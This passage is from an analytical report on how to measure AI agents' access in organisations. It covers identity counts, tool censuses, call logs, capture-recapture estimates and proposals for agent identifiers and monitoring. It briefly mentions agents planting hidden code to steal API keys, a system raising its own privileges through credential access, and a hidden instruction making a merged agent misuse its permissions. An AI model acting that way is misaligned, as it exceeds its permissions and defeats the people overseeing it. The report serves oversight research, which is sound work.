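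| Source | Share that acts or writes | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Stein | 65% | downloads, each counted as one use of every tool on the server |
| Composio | 7% | requests to apps in one week |
| Atlassian | nearly a third | calls to its own MCP server |

Stein's figure is higher partly because it concerns what agents could do with the tools people install. An agent may read ten times before it makes one change, but it has the tool for making changes all along. "Action" is also a broader category than "write". An agent that clicks through a news website uses an action tool in Stein's classification, even though it changes nothing.

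The gap between Composio and Atlassian is harder to explain, because both count requests. Some of it comes from the kind of work. Composio publishes the number of reads per write for each job, from which the share of writes follows:

| Job | Reads per write | Share of writes |
|---|---|---|
| customer support | 1.8 | 36% |
| documents and files | 5 | 17% |
| code and issues | 6 | 14% |
| tasks | 22 | 4% |
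| email | 44 | 2% |
| calendars | 108 | 1% |

Communication apps supply over 40 per cent of Composio's requests, which lowers its average share of writes. But Atlassian's products are for tasks, issues and documents. At Composio's rates for these kinds of app, agents would write in 4 to 17 per cent of calls, so the difference in apps leaves at least half of Atlassian's figure unexplained.

Another part may come from what counts as one call. According to Atlassian, an agent that fetches a task also gets related material, such as the original brief and the chat in which the plan changed. Suppose an agent needs a task, two documents and a chat thread before it posts a comment. If one call returns all four, half of the agent's calls are writes. If it has to request each item separately, as it might through Composio, only a fifth are writes, even though it reads and changes the same things.

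Atlassian's and Composio's figures are not strong evidence about agents in general. Atlassian does not say how it obtained its figure or what period it covers, and the post containing it advertises new functions for writing. Composio calls its own figures indicative.

A low share of writes wouldn't mean that agents have little access. Atlassian reports more than five million calls every working day, so if a third were writes, that would be over 1.6 million changes a day. Two per cent of Composio's requests are deletions, so an agent sending 1,000 requests at that rate would delete something about 20 times. It would need permission to delete, and the log doesn't show what else that permission covers.

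### Risky actions and missing credentials

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Anthropic had its model Claude judge each call from the surrounding text. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8 per cent, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Eighty per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved. Anthropic treats the last figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

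The study covers a single company's models, and Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones. The riskiest group of calls involved planting hidden code to steal API keys, and Anthropic expects many such calls were security tests. Anthropic also could not link separate calls into sessions, so the 0.8 per cent figure could miss harm from a combination of calls.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, and found that 12 per cent of the stops Claude initiated were to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. If the user responds by pasting in an existing password, the agent's access grows but the number of machine identities stays the same.

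New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Approval is usually a setting in the agent program, so an agent that must ask before each change may have the same accounts and permissions as one that doesn't have to ask. The agent that doesn't have to ask can do much more before anybody notices.

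### A larger census of tools

In May 2026 the AI company Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 public MCP servers in seven directories. Its paper *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) reports that a language model judged 2.6 per cent of them able to carry out a complete task from an American government database of occupations, such as creating an image with software. Most of the others perform a small step of a task, and a substantial share are for running agents, for example by registering them or managing their identities.

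Cohere calls the 2.6 per cent a floor because the count excludes companies' private tools. The number of tools that pass the test, about 18,000, is a floor if the model classified them correctly, but the percentage is a floor only if private tools pass more often than public ones. Cohere thinks they may, because companies probably build many of them for routine office work.

The census has nearly four times as many tools as Stein's data from three months earlier. If the number of tools had kept growing at Stein's rate, about 32 per cent a month, there would have been about 406,000 in May. In that case, the other 290,000 in the census must come from wider searching and looser rules for inclusion. Tool counts, like identity counts, therefore depend heavily on where the researcher looks.

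### Access without activity

An identity inventory can include access that does not appear in the other records. When a firm stops using an agent, the agent no longer makes calls that would appear in the logs, and nobody downloads its tools again, but its account may still be open. A coding agent that uses a developer's login can appear in those other records without being counted separately in the inventory, because it has no identity of its own.

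| Agent | Identity inventory | Log of calls | Public list of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| works daily with its own account and public tools | included | included | its tools only |
| retired, but its account still works | included | missing | its tools only |
| works daily in a developer's login | missing | included | its tools only |
| works daily with its own account and in-house tools | included | only in the firm's own log | missing |

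An identity inventory should also cover everything in one organisation, whereas Composio and Anthropic each see part of the activity in many. The inventory is therefore a better starting point for an inspector who wants to know about one hospital, although it can't show what the hospital's agents did.

### Do the trends agree?

Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools for agents grew 36-fold and their downloads grew about 175-fold. Over roughly the same period, the survey that CyberArk began and Palo Alto Networks continued found that machine identities per human rose by a third, while Sysdig's telemetry showed hardly any change.

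The survey's increase is compatible with very rapid growth in agents, but also with none. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 82 machine identities per human in 2025, or 0.82, belonged to agents. If these had multiplied by 36, as the tools did, there would be about 29.5 a year later. Adding the 81.2 ordinary identities gives 110.7, close to the survey's 109. But ordinary identities growing by a third, with no new agents, would give about the same total. Identity and tool counts both rose, but this is weak support for the proxy because very different amounts of AI access can produce nearly the same identity count, and almost everything in computing grew that year.

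### How to test the proxy

A proper test would compare the count of machine identities with an independent map of what agents can reach. Auditors would draw organisations at random from a business register, grouped by size and industry, because a security vendor's customers are not typical. In each organisation, one team would count the machine identities under a fixed definition. A second team, without knowing the count, would look for agents, including those using employees' logins, and map what they can reach. Both teams would repeat this work in the same organisations every six months for at least two years.

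Five invented organisations show what such a test might find. Reach is the number of different actions an organisation's agents could take between them.

| Organisation | Identities, first audit | Identities, a year later | Agents' reach, first audit | Agents' reach, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 40,000 | 44,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| hospital | 9,000 | 9,450 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| retailer | 5,000 | 8,000 | 300 | 300 |
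| software firm | 2,000 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| start-up | 400 | 800 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| all five | 56,400 | 64,650 | 12,800 | 15,000 |

The count does not track AI access within individual organisations. Reach tripled at the bank, where the count grew by a tenth, and halved at the software firm, where the count grew by a fifth. The differences don't show in the last row, where the totals rise by similar amounts, 15 and 17 per cent. The count is even worse at ranking the organisations by reach. In the first audit, the rank correlation between the two is −0.6, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings), so an inspector looking for the most AI access would do better to start with the organisations that have the lowest counts.

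The totals may match by chance, so the audits have to continue for several rounds. The auditors should also check whether the count predicts AI agents' access better than the number of employees does. The count and the access both tend to grow with an organisation's size, so they could correlate across a large sample for that reason alone.

Such a study would be expensive, because someone has to trace what each organisation's passwords and keys give access to. A small sample also gives extreme cases a lot of weight, and the start-up alone accounts for over half of the reach in the second year. Organisations that agree to an audit probably keep better records than those that refuse, so the results might make the count look like a better measure of access than it is. Even so, a few dozen audits would provide better evidence than another survey of several thousand managers, because the auditors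 would measure both quantities in the same organisations.

### Estimating the agents that nobody listed

The second team's hardest job is to find the agents, and it will miss some. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake, can estimate how many agents the team missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and let them go, then catch some more and see how many are marked.

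Suppose a firm's registry lists 300 agents, a scan of its devices finds 200, and 60 are on both lists. The registry contains 60 of the 200 agents in the scan, or 30 per cent. If it contains 30 per cent of all agents too, then the total is

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000.

The two lists together contain 440 different agents (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 are on neither. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by nearly 200 in either direction.

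The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an agent in the registry is as likely as any other to turn up in the scan. This is doubtful because an agent that the IT department approved is more likely both to be registered and to run on a computer that the department can scan. Suppose the firm really has 1,000 agents, 400 of them approved.

| | Approved | Unapproved | All |
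|---|---|---|---|
| agents that exist | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| in the registry | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| in the scan | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| in both | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| estimate | 400 | 600 | 600 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap is now 100 and the estimate for the whole firm falls to 600, which is 400 too few. Estimating each group separately gives the correct total of 1,000 (400 plus 600). However, the analyst must know which groups matter, and the estimates are unreliable when few agents appear on both lists. One more unapproved agent on both lists would have lowered the estimate for that group from 600 to 480.

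The estimate can also be too high if the registry mostly lists agents that run only in the cloud, which a device scan can't find. For example, 500 of 1,000 agents might run only in the cloud and the other 500 on devices. If the registry lists 250 of the cloud agents and 50 of the device agents, and a scan finds 200 of the device agents, about 20 agents would appear in both. The estimate would then be 3,000 agents instead of 1,000.

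Matching the two lists is also difficult. An agent may be listed as "invoice helper" in the registry but appear in the scan as a process with a technical name. If the analyst recognises only 30 of the 60 matches, the estimate doubles to 2,000. Agents that start and stop between the two searches cause similar problems, and so do copies that have separate entries in only one of the lists. A third list, such as one of the accounts that send requests to model providers, would help reveal some of these problems.

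### A better indicator

With these estimates, an organisation could report something more informative than its number of machine identities. It would need at least four figures:

- the number of agents with *write permission*, meaning that they can create, change or delete something in a business system, whichever identity they use to do it
- the *reach* of those agents together, counting each system once
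- the *time* for which their permissions are valid, including automatic renewals
- the estimated *coverage*, which is the share of all agents that the organisation has found

The last figure keeps readers from mistaking better searching for growing access. For example, the firm with an estimated 1,000 agents might spend six months searching for them and tightening their permissions.

| | March | September |
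|---|---|---|
| known agents | 440 | 700 |
| estimated coverage | 44% | 70% |
| known agents with write permission | 120 | 140 |
| estimated total with write permission | 273 | 200 |
| systems that known agents can change, out of 80 | 35 | 12 |
| average valid time per month | 600 hours | 200 hours |

The number of known agents with write permission rose from 120 to 140, but dividing by coverage (120 / 0.44 and 140 / 0.70) gives an estimated fall of about a quarter in the total. This assumes that undiscovered agents are as likely to have write permission as known ones. They may well be more likely to have it if employees hide the agents that break the rules. Dividing by coverage can't correct reach, because an undiscovered agent might add ten new systems or none.

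Multiplying the figures into a single score would let a firm offset dangerous access with short-lived credentials, even though an agent can do serious damage in minutes. Keeping the figures separate also lets an inspector decide that three particular systems, such as those that control drug doses, matter more than the other 77.

### Targets and sales

Any such indicator would become less reliable once people had a reason to influence it. If a regulator told firms to halve their number of agents with write permission, a firm could merge ten narrow agents into one with all their permissions. The count would fall by nine, but a single hidden instruction could then cause the merged agent to misuse all of those permissions. Managers might also rename agents as "workflows" or run them under employees' logins, where they are harder to find.

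A firm could also manipulate the other figures. It could improve its reach figure by defining several systems as one, or report the lifetime of a single token and leave out the renewals. Coverage is perhaps the easiest to manipulate. Suppose the firm copies all the agents from its device scan into its registry, as it should, and then compares the two lists. The registry now has 440 agents, including all 200 from the scan, so the formula gives 440 × 200 / 200 = 440. The firm can then report that it has found every agent, even though 560 remain unknown. To avoid this, an auditor has to run a new scan that was not used to fill the registry.

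Sellers have incentives too, and these depend on what they sell. A company that sells identity management benefits from a high count, while one that sells tools for discovering agents benefits from a low estimate of coverage. Atlassian benefits from a high share of writes, which suggests that agents do useful work in its products. Anthropic, which sells the models, would rather report that few actions are irreversible. It also published the limits of its data in some detail, which sellers of identity software rarely do. Fixed definitions and auditors without a product to sell would reduce these distortions, although audited firms would still learn what the auditors look for.

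### Proposals for tracking agents and their permissions

Much of the work in these audits is needed because agents don't identify themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an *agent identifier* to an agent's requests, to indicate that an agent sent them and perhaps which one. For a request to an online service, the identifier could be as simple as an extra line in the request's header. If the clerk's browser agent attached one when it paid an invoice, the bank could tell the agent's payments from the clerk's, even though both use her login.

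The identifier could link to an *agent card*, which lists the tools the particular agent can use, its intended permissions and goals, and whether a person or another agent started it. Chan and colleagues suggest that such information would help regulators understand how widely agents are used, and that statistics based on identifiers could show how often agents operate in high-risk settings. This information would reflect delegated access much more closely than an identity count does. But a card would list intended permissions, and the agent's actual access may be much broader.

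One proposal pairs identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring would flag an agent that breaks a clear rule, for example by exceeding its permissions or starting many helpers. Logs would record what agents did, for later investigation. The company that runs an agent sees everything it sends, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its tool, so the two would keep different logs. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to support identifiers that also name the developer responsible, and to work with developers on analysing agents' behaviour.

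*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by the research organisation Apollo Research, recommends that organisations review each means of acting before giving it to an AI system. They should ask whether the task requires it, consider every action it would make possible, and then use permissions to block as many of the harmful actions as they can. For example, a system with access to the management of cloud accounts and credentials could raise its own privileges. The playbook also recommends repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. Firms that did this and kept the results would have much of the data needed for the four-figure indicator, including a record of the access they had removed.

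Chan and colleagues point out that governments or companies could use these measures for surveillance, because if agents do much of a person's business, information about the agents is almost information about the person. They suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and sharing totals instead of individual records with most users of the data. They do not recommend introducing the measures immediately.

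Someone has to attach identifiers to agents, and the obvious candidates are the companies that run agents as a service. People who download a model and run an agent on their own hardware bypass those companies. Cloud providers might notice a very large deployment of this kind, but a firm would still have to scan an employee's laptop to find a single agent running on it.
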